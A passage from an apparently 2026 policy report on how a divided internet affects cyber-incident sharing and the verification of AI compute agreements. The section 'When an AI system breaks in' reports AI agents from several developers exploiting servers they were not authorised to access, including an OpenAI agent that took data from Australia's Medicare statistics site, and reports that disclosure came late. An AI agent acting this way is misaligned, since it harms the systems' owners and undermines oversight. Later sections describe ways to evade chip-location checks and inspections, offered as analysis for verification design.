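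A split between blocs doesn't fully explain the directory's limits. China and Iran spoke most often in the UN talks on confidence-building, and China, the Netherlands, Czechia and Singapore all supported a failed proposal to add vulnerability disclosure to the agreed measures. Some states raised concerns about connecting the directory to a platform for sharing information in real time, and few supported a compulsory message format. Dominioni attributes this partly to concern for sovereignty, since each government wanted to control what it shared. The directory could therefore help one government ask another to stop an attack, but it is too slow to warn thousands of companies within hours.

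The UN working group that created the directory ended in July 2025, and a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, has replaced it. At the forum's first full meeting, in July 2026, many states described AI as a force multiplier for attackers, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Russia asked for legally binding agreements, a better directory and UN-run cyber exercises, according to a Russian account, *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

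Vanuatu complained that small governments have only a handful of officials to answer all these channels. Its delegate said confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used", according to a United Nations transcript. With so few officials, a country could be listed in every directory and still fail to answer an urgent message.

The forum may also lack people who see attacks first-hand. In Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement* (2026), more than 30 organisations and experts protested at an "unprecedented" number of objections to outside participants. Some states defended the objections as a way to avoid politicising the talks. But security companies hold much of the data on current attacks, so keeping them out makes the talks less useful for sharing it.

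The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, also has regional confidence-building measures for cyber incidents. *Multilateral cooperation and confidence-building in cyberspace*, an analysis from the German think tank SWP republished by PubAffairs Bruxelles, argues that these measures get comparatively little attention even as incidents involving states increase.

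### America's expiring law

Companies hesitate to share reports when doing so could get them sued. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the federal government. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. The law has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the current extension runs out on 11 December 2026 and that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035.

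Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will support a long-term renewal of the law only with an amendment that stops the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. This dispute has nothing to do with foreign countries.

The effects seem modest so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have kept new organisations from starting to share. That is hard to check because nobody records which companies decided not to join.

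Daniel was more worried about cuts to federal agencies. The cybersecurity agency CISA now issues fewer alerts, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology adds context to only some of the vulnerabilities it records. He blames reduced staff and money for both. Defenders abroad also use these free American records, so the cuts probably hurt them and give their governments a reason to build alternatives.

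The Trump administration has also made reporting less risky. On 13 November its AI task force urged regulators to go easy on victims of AI-powered attacks for at least 12 months, warning that strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect" on reporting. In *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, Uren (2026) agrees that it would be perverse to punish organisations for defences that were good enough a year ago. The policy may produce more reports to American agencies, but it doesn't require those agencies to share any of them with other countries.

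### When an AI system breaks in

In an ordinary attack, the victim usually has the best evidence and decides whether to report the attack. When a company's own AI agent breaks into someone else's system during training or testing, the company has a record of what the agent did, while the victim may have noticed nothing.

This happened to Australia in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it turned to a statistics website for Medicare, the public health insurance system. On 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to run its own instructions on the website's server without an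 account, and it retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information.

OpenAI reported the breach on 10 September by emailing an address meant for public tip-offs. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked the inbox once a day and saw the email about 36 hours later. They first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

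| Period in 2026 | What caused the delay | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | Up to 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | At least 29 |
| 10 to 22 September | Australia had the email but had not contacted OpenAI | 12 |

Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after the agent had used it. Anyone else who found it during that time could have used it too. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give a full account, but admitted that it should have shared its early findings sooner (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). A single sentence in August naming the affected page would have been enough for Services Australia to start looking.

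The United States and Australia are close allies with open connections to each other, so neither a firewall nor a data localization law caused these delays. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident in July had prompted it to review old training and evaluation runs. Australia was also slow, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the email for nine days.

### Different companies, different disclosures

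Each AI company has mostly decided for itself what to make public. OpenAI confirmed its role in the Hugging Face break-in five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI had not disclosed the Medicare breach when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in September. He also described the breach in a speech at the UN and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late notice, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*.

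OpenAI then named four Australian agencies whose websites its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. OpenAI said the health institute's case had not met its criterion for disclosure because the access "seemed consistent with public access", although the agent had tried and failed to get the institute's non-public data. Failed attempts do little harm to the target, but they are good evidence about whether a system stays under control, so a rule that leaves them out hides some of the most useful warnings.

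Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, but did not name them, according to Smalley and Greig. By 9 September it had disclosed four such incidents. In October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary committee that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with the country's government systems. This was useful to Australia, but outsiders can't check it without the transcripts.

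Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents during tests. CNN reported Meta's in August, and in September the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The number of incidents each company finds doesn't show which is safer, because a thorough search of its records will turn up more incidents than a cursory one.

### Who has to tell whom

Existing laws mostly don't send reports where they would help a victim abroad. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The Medicare breach probably would not have counted, because the law covers a loss of control only when it causes death or injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI,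 Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Neither set of rules requires a company to warn a government elsewhere if the company's agent has entered that government's server.

New rules may fill the gap. Australia plans AI safety legislation in 2027, and OpenAI offered in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Britain wants its proposed Manchester Compact to cover incident disclosure too.

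An easier improvement would be a list of emergency contacts that companies could use. The UN directory serves governments, and when states discussed contact points for the private sector, China and the United States were both cautious. With such a list, OpenAI could have reached a team on duty instead of an inbox that staff read once a day.

Separation between blocs would make this problem much worse. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American agency, the company would have to admit this to a government that already bans some Chinese AI products and might treat the accident as a state attack. The company would be tempted to stay silent, but if the agency found the intrusion itself, it would have even less reason to believe the break-in was an accident. The channel for AI incidents that the US and China set up in September could help if companies tell their own governments quickly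 enough.

### Reports in the wrong hands

The main argument against wide sharing is that adversaries read the reports too. A hacking group that learns which of its addresses defenders have found will abandon them, and a report that describes how an intruder got in can help others do the same. Governments also worry that a warning will reveal how their intelligence agencies obtained the information. Concern about leaks led Microsoft to stop sending some Chinese companies sample exploit code in advance.

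Defenders usually handle this by sharing reports in tiers. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, a common labelling system, a red report is only for its recipients, an amber one can also go to people in their organisations and clients who need it, a green one can go to other defenders, and a clear one can go to anyone. Malaysia has raised the protocol at the UN as a possible shared standard. The labels depend on trust, because they can't stop a recipient from forwarding a red report.

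Tiered sharing works best when the sender splits up the report. The attackers already know which addresses and methods they used, so publishing those reveals only that someone has noticed. That is a drawback if investigators are still watching them, but a much smaller one once an attack is spreading. The victims' names and the source of the warning can stay with a few people. A government could send the addresses and methods to a rival's CERT within an hour and share the rest only with allies. If it withholds even the addresses and methods, attackers can still use the rival's unprotected machines to attack everyone else.

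The risk of leaks is a weak excuse for delaying reports of AI incidents. Full transcripts could teach others how an agent broke in and could reveal a company's methods, but the victim's security team needs only a few lines giving the affected system, the time and the flaw.

### Comparing warning times

To test whether blocs share less as they separate, researchers could record when each country's CERT first warned about the same attack campaign. They would use only campaigns that hit several blocs, and leave out those by state hackers, since a government is unlikely to warn the world about its own hackers. If the gap between British and Chinese warnings had grown since 2022 while the gap between British and Canadian warnings had not, that would be good evidence that separation slows sharing. If both gaps had grown, staff cuts or the number of attacks would be a better explanation.

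Tracking public warnings would miss private messages between response teams. FIRST could survey its members each year about how often they hear from teams in other blocs, and how quickly. The UN could publish the share of contacts in each region who answer its test emails within 24 hours.

Companies would need to publish the dates when they discovered each AI-caused incident and told the victim. Researchers could then compare the delays for victims in the company's own country, allied countries and rival countries. Australia's wait of at least 29 days is a starting point for allied countries. If American victims typically waited as long, the problem would be how AI companies handle incidents. If victims in rival countries waited much longer or were never told, the division between blocs would be the more likely cause.

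## How fragmentation affects the verification of AI agreements

Incident reports cover only what a company or government is willing to disclose. An agreement to limit dangerous AI would need stronger evidence, because each party would fear that a rival was secretly breaking it. Verification, in which the parties check on one another, is meant to prevent AI disasters. Cybersecurity matters to verification mainly because a government may refuse to let in inspectors it suspects of spying.

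Fragmentation would barely affect some verification methods but would ruin others, especially those that could reveal an AI facility a government has not declared.

### What an agreement might limit

Training the strongest AI models takes many thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so most proposed AI agreements limit computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them set numerical limits and would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ total arithmetic operations.

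That thousandfold range decides how large a data centre a cheat would need. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second if training uses 40% of its top speed. At that rate, reaching each limit would take:

| Limit | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

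Newer chips are faster, so a cheater would need fewer of them. Even so, only a very large site could break the looser limit within a year, while a site with 1,000 chips could break the stricter one in a month.

Any limit would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers train a dangerous model with less computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore considers agreements that restrict research as well as training. Inspectors might, for example, review a company's training data for forbidden improvements. Such checks work only on chips that inspectors already monitor, so a team in a secret data centre would escape them.

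### Checking declared chips

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a verification system that many later proposals build on. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read the fingerprints, and rerun parts of the recorded training to check whether the results matched.

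Inspectors would not need to examine many chips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and used 2,000 of them for a banned run. If inspectors examine 150 at random, the chance they miss all 2,000 is about 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 5%. This assumes the inspectors have a complete list of chips, since they can't sample chips they don't know about.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that most technical methods needed years of further work, but that letting inspectors into data centres could often replace them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as usable now, though they take a lot of labour and can't monitor continuously.

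Inspectors can be fooled too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that US prosecutors allege three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the right labels. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

### Which checks need an open internet

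*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, sorts ten methods by whether a country can use them alone, needs access to the other country, or needs an agreement about hardware. Sorting them by how much they depend on an open internet gives a different order, because an analyst can read a foreign company's filings without permission, but only if the website is accessible from abroad.

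| Method | What it can reveal | What it needs from the country being checked |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres, declared or not | Nothing |
| Inspectors on site | Whether declared chips are in place and what they run | Visas and access |
| Recalling random chips by courier | Whether declared chips are still in the country | Owners who comply quickly |
| Live video from data centres | Whether declared chips are in place | Access and a reliable connection abroad |
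| Chips that report their location | Where working chips are | A fast connection to trusted servers |
| Company filings, permits and tenders | Who owns chips, and possible undeclared sites | Websites that foreigners can open |
| Whistleblowers | Almost anything, including secret sites | A safe way to contact outsiders |

Fragmentation barely affects satellites, inspectors or couriers. Avellar and Grunewald suggested the courier method for American export controls. Officials would ask an owner to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, too little time to bring it back from a country where it isn't allowed. Even a country with no internet connection could comply.

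Satellites have a different weakness in that they can miss small data centres. Data centres are recognisable by their cooling equipment, and smaller sites need less of it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, but missed all four below that. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling as a supermarket or a mid-size office. Finding one mostly takes reading records or talking to insiders, the methods that depend most on open connections.

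### Locating a chip by signal delay

Delay-based location is the remote check closest to being ready. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, while the server times the exchange. The signature proves which chip answered, and the time limits how far away the chip can be, as with the servers behind European websites.

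Light covers about 200 km of ordinary optical fibre per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is about 2,000 km away, or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. The round trip also includes the time the chip spends signing, so the true limit is 100 km shorter for each millisecond of signing.

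A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less than a fast one. Suppose a chip in Beijing answers a server in Seoul, about 950 km away, in 40 milliseconds. The chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km of the server. If equipment at China's national gateways adds another 60 milliseconds, the limit grows to 10,000 km, a quarter of the way around the Earth. A firewall can therefore spoil the proof by adding delay, but it can't make a distant chip look near, because it can't shorten the time light needs.

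The rule is based on a signal speed of 200 km per millisecond, which is the speed in ordinary fibre. Signals travel almost 50% faster by radio or through newer hollow fibre. A cautious inspector would therefore use the speed of light in a vacuum, which means a 10-millisecond reply must have come from within 1,500 km. In the Singapore example, that still rules out Hainan.

Many systems also estimate the distance instead of calculating a limit, and a cheat can fool an estimate. *GeoFINDR* (Ider and Laurent, 2025) reports measurements between machines at known locations. Replies that took about 20 milliseconds came from machines between 250 and 1,100 km away, though light could have covered 2,000 km each way in that time. Because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, a system might reasonably read 20 milliseconds as "about 700 km". A cheat with a direct private line could then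 answer from 1,800 km away and appear to be 700 km away. Avellar and Grunewald warn about this use of "dark fibre", cable that its owner has laid but not put into public service. The calculated limit would still be correct, because the chip would be within 2,000 km.

Stealing the chip's secret key is a more serious attack. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security problem, because a thief could load the key into another computer next to the landmark server and have it answer for a chip on another continent. An attacker who controlled the landmark server could also falsify its timings. Current AI is good at finding flaws in software, which makes both attacks more likely.

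The method can be precise when it has many landmarks and open connections. Ider and Laurent tested their version on a computer south of Paris, in a set-up where the cloud provider lies about the location, and located it to within about 22 km. They used a public network of about 850 measuring machines and assumed that the computer could exchange messages with them freely, which would not be true behind a strict national firewall.

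### Servers inside the border

Governments could solve much of the firewall problem by agreeing to put landmark servers inside each country. The timed messages would then never cross the national gateway. Only the signed results would have to leave the country, and they would be just as good a day late. Inspectors could carry them out by hand. The host government would have more chances to tamper with such a server, so the other parties would have to build, seal and inspect it.

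Agreements would also need a rule for chips that don't respond. An unresponsive chip might be in a smuggler's warehouse, since the method works only on chips that are installed and connected. It might also be broken or cut off by an internet shutdown. Any chips in Iran would have looked missing during the country's 2026 blackout.

Nuclear monitoring has already faced the problem of telling a technical failure from deliberate silence. The organisation that monitors for nuclear tests runs stations around the world that send data to Vienna. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian stations that measure radioactive particles stopped transmitting. Their operators blamed communication problems, while a Russian official pointed out that sending the data was voluntary. At least two stations later resumed and sent the missing data. A divided internet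 would make claims of technical failure more believable, and so more useful to a country that was cheating. An AI agreement could deal with this by treating a long silence as grounds for an inspection, whatever its cause.

### American law on chip location

The United States is close to requiring checks on where its exported chips go, though to enforce its own export controls rather than a treaty. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that shows whether a chip has gone somewhere forbidden. The options include timing the chip's replies and periodic inspections. Rehman, who admits to having no legal training, objects that owners could hide evidence before an inspection they expected.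 Rehman also wants the bill's optional register of exported chips to be compulsory, partly because a future treaty could use it.

The bill was one of three chip measures that congressional leaders were trying to add to the annual defence bill in early December. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, signalled support for a set of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed.

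The technology is probably feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, but it has been developing its own location software. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million to write the chip software and $2.5–12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers, which is tiny compared with Nvidia's profits.

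If one country builds a system to enforce its own export controls, countries could find it harder to agree on a shared one. Another of the three bills would stop sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, so the best American chips would not be in China to respond to a server. Beijing has denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese officials had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over the risk of back doors in its H20 chip, citing American proposals for tracking. Nvidia denied that the chip had back doors.

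If Chinese companies switch to Huawei's chips, American landmark servers will have no keys to recognise them. The switch would also weaken the most promising way to track new chips, which is to monitor their production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work because so few factories can make advanced chips and the memory and machinery they need. A full Chinese supply chain would add factories that outsiders could monitor only with Beijing's consent. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls help in the short term, because they keep chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to agree.

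### China's public records

Outsiders know who owns most of the world's leading AI chips. According to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It could attribute another 1.1 million only to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners elsewhere, so the gaps extend beyond China. Epoch also uses building permits, company documents and satellite images to find individual data centres.

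Since about 2022, China has closed many of the sources that foreigners had used to study Chinese AI in detail. For example, *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used 343 public contracts from 2020 to work out what kinds of AI the Chinese military was buying.

In spring 2023, the academic database CNKI told universities abroad that they would lose access to some of its collections, including dissertations and statistical yearbooks. Users abroad also lost some or all of their access to the company databases Wind and Qichacha. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank reports based on open sources, including the Georgetown centre's, had prompted the restrictions.

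Chinese government websites have also become harder to open from abroad. Vincent Brussee of Leiden University tried thousands of them from outside China and found that many did not load, some because of deliberate blocking. Websites can also fail to load because of technical problems such as a badly configured server, so a count of failures overstates the blocking.

Researchers can get around location blocks as hackers do, by renting a server in China, or they can ask someone there to look. But this has become riskier. In March 2023, police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained five Chinese employees. A few months later, China widened its counter-espionage law to cover any documents and data related to national security. A researcher in Beijing may now feel less safe doing this work than a colleague in Washington using a rented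 server.

Chinese analysts can still read American building permits, court records and company filings, but American analysts can see less and less of the Chinese equivalents. American negotiators would therefore have reason to ask for more inspections in China than they offered at home, and Chinese officials would probably reject that as unfair.

The autumn's attacks could make this worse in other countries. A ministry that blocks foreign addresses to keep out AI agents also blocks foreign analysts, even if unintentionally. It could avoid this by publishing copies of its records on a server with no connection to its working systems. Attackers could take that server offline, but they would not get into anything important.

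### How isolation could help

Some proposals would enforce an agreement by sealing AI data centres or restricting their connections. In one version that Scher and Thiergart think is especially promising, inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips. The chips in each group would have fast links to one another but only a very slow connection to anything else.

Limiting communication between groups of chips works because using a finished AI model takes far less communication than training one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group can send out one megabyte a second. Sending 100,000 words of text a second would use only about half of that. Training across many groups requires repeatedly exchanging updates to the whole model. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one uncompressed update is two terabytes and would take 23 days to send. Compressed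 a hundredfold, it would still take more than five hours, and training takes thousands of updates or more. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the company's code. The limit would have to tighten as compression improved.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips in a way that both sides could trust, so that inspectors could check it later. The device would be much easier to install in a data centre with a single guarded exit than in one with dozens of connections. Sealing a site would also make it harder for hackers to steal a model or for an AI system to escape.

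Supporters of isolating critical systems can therefore cite some of the verification proposals in their favour, but the proposals give less support to national borders online. A national firewall doesn't stop data centres inside the country from training a model together. It could only hinder a training run split between countries, and a government secretly taking part in one would let the traffic through.

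Internet borders might still help by making governments feel secure enough to accept inspectors. An inspector in an AI laboratory could steal a model, or plant a device that lets others steal it. A government that is already losing secrets to foreign hackers may not want to add that risk. If a firewall or domestic software stopped most of that theft, the government might consider the risk from inspectors manageable.

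The historical evidence for this argument is limited. Iraq accused United Nations weapons inspectors of spying in the 1990s, and in 1999 American officials acknowledged that their intelligence services had worked through the inspection teams. Governments therefore have good reason to worry about inspectors, but a firewall doesn't protect against inspectors who are already in the building. The Soviet Union was far more closed than any country with an internet connection is today, and for decades it refused most inspections on its territory. It accepted thorough inspections in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, while Mikhail Gorbachev was opening the country up.

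The Cold War shows that rivals can verify an agreement with very little open communication. The first limits on strategic missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites and other means that each side could use by itself. In the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the signals from their missile tests and, with few exceptions, not to encrypt them. Governments could do something similar for AI by opening a narrow channel for verification data through otherwise closed borders. That would cover declared chips well. But satellites, which could spot large missile silos, would miss much of what matters for AI because a cluster of 1,000 chips fits in an ordinary building.

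### The state of diplomacy

No agreement in force limits how powerful an AI system a country may train, so inspectors have nothing to verify yet. The most ambitious government plan is Britain's Manchester Compact, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree to in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Russia and the European Union. Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker in September, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

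The plan has four "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public hear about risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

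Under this plan, independent experts would check companies. Its four points include no checks by one state on another and no limit on computing power that inspectors could measure. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and those could be more specific.

Limits on training might be easier to verify than promises about good behaviour, because inspectors can already count chips but nobody can yet certify that a very capable model will always stay under human control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute has told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

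Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting the international deal ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. According to Gillies, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, welcomed the initiative on the day his government disclosed AI-assisted attacks on its networks. The attacks may therefore be helping diplomacy a little, at least among allies. But Canada and Britain would probably have trusted each other's reports anyway, and the hard part is reaching an agreement that includes Washington and Beijing.

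The new AI incident channel between the United States and China could help with verification by letting one side explain why thousands of its chips had stopped communicating, but it doesn't give the other side a way to check the explanation. China's draft export controls might also require a Chinese company to get a licence before showing foreign inspectors how a restricted model works, so an agreement would need an exemption for inspections.

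In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue. Both deal only with non-military uses, and neither can inspect anything. The panel might still help by establishing facts that rivals accept, such as how much computing a dangerous model needs. A treaty would probably need an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines records of nuclear material with visits, cameras and satellite images. In the 1980s, that agency checked the sites Iraq had declared but failed to detect its secret weapons programme, and it has since drawn on much wider information about each country. An AI inspectorate that relied on declared sites could miss secret work in the same way.

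### Testing verification across a border

Researchers could test delay-based location across national firewalls now, without a treaty, because the measuring network that Ider and Laurent used publishes the known positions of its machines. For each country, researchers could calculate how often timing alone would prove that a machine was inside the border, first using landmark servers abroad and then using domestic ones. If Chinese or Russian machines did much worse than German ones with foreign servers but about as well with domestic servers, a treaty could deal with firewalls by placing servers inside each country. If they did worse with both, the method would be too unreliable for the countries where it mattered most.

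Measuring how much the loss of public records hurts verification would take a search exercise. A friendly government could ask two teams of analysts to find every site in its country with more than 1,000 AI chips. One team would have the open internet, and the other would have only the kinds of records that a foreigner can now open in China. Officials who knew the true list would score both teams. If the team with the open internet found many more sites, that would mean closed records help cheats hide. If both teams missed most of the small sites, the main problem would be that small sites are hard to find even with an open internet. The government could then hide a new site and repeat the test, because a real cheat would also try to stay out of the records.

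The claim that secure countries are more willing to admit inspectors is harder to test, because so few AI inspections have taken place. A small pilot would provide some evidence. The United States and China could each open one declared data centre to the other's inspectors, or to inspectors from a country both accept, and cut its outside connections during the visit. The negotiating records might show whether this precaution persuaded security officials to agree. If they refused even with the connections cut, fear of hackers was probably not the main obstacle.

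The text of the Manchester Compact will be the earliest sign of what governments will accept. A clause that let states check one another, even just by counting chips at declared sites, would go further than anything agreed so far. If China or Russia accepted such a clause while keeping its firewall, that would be good evidence that a verified agreement can coexist with a divided internet.
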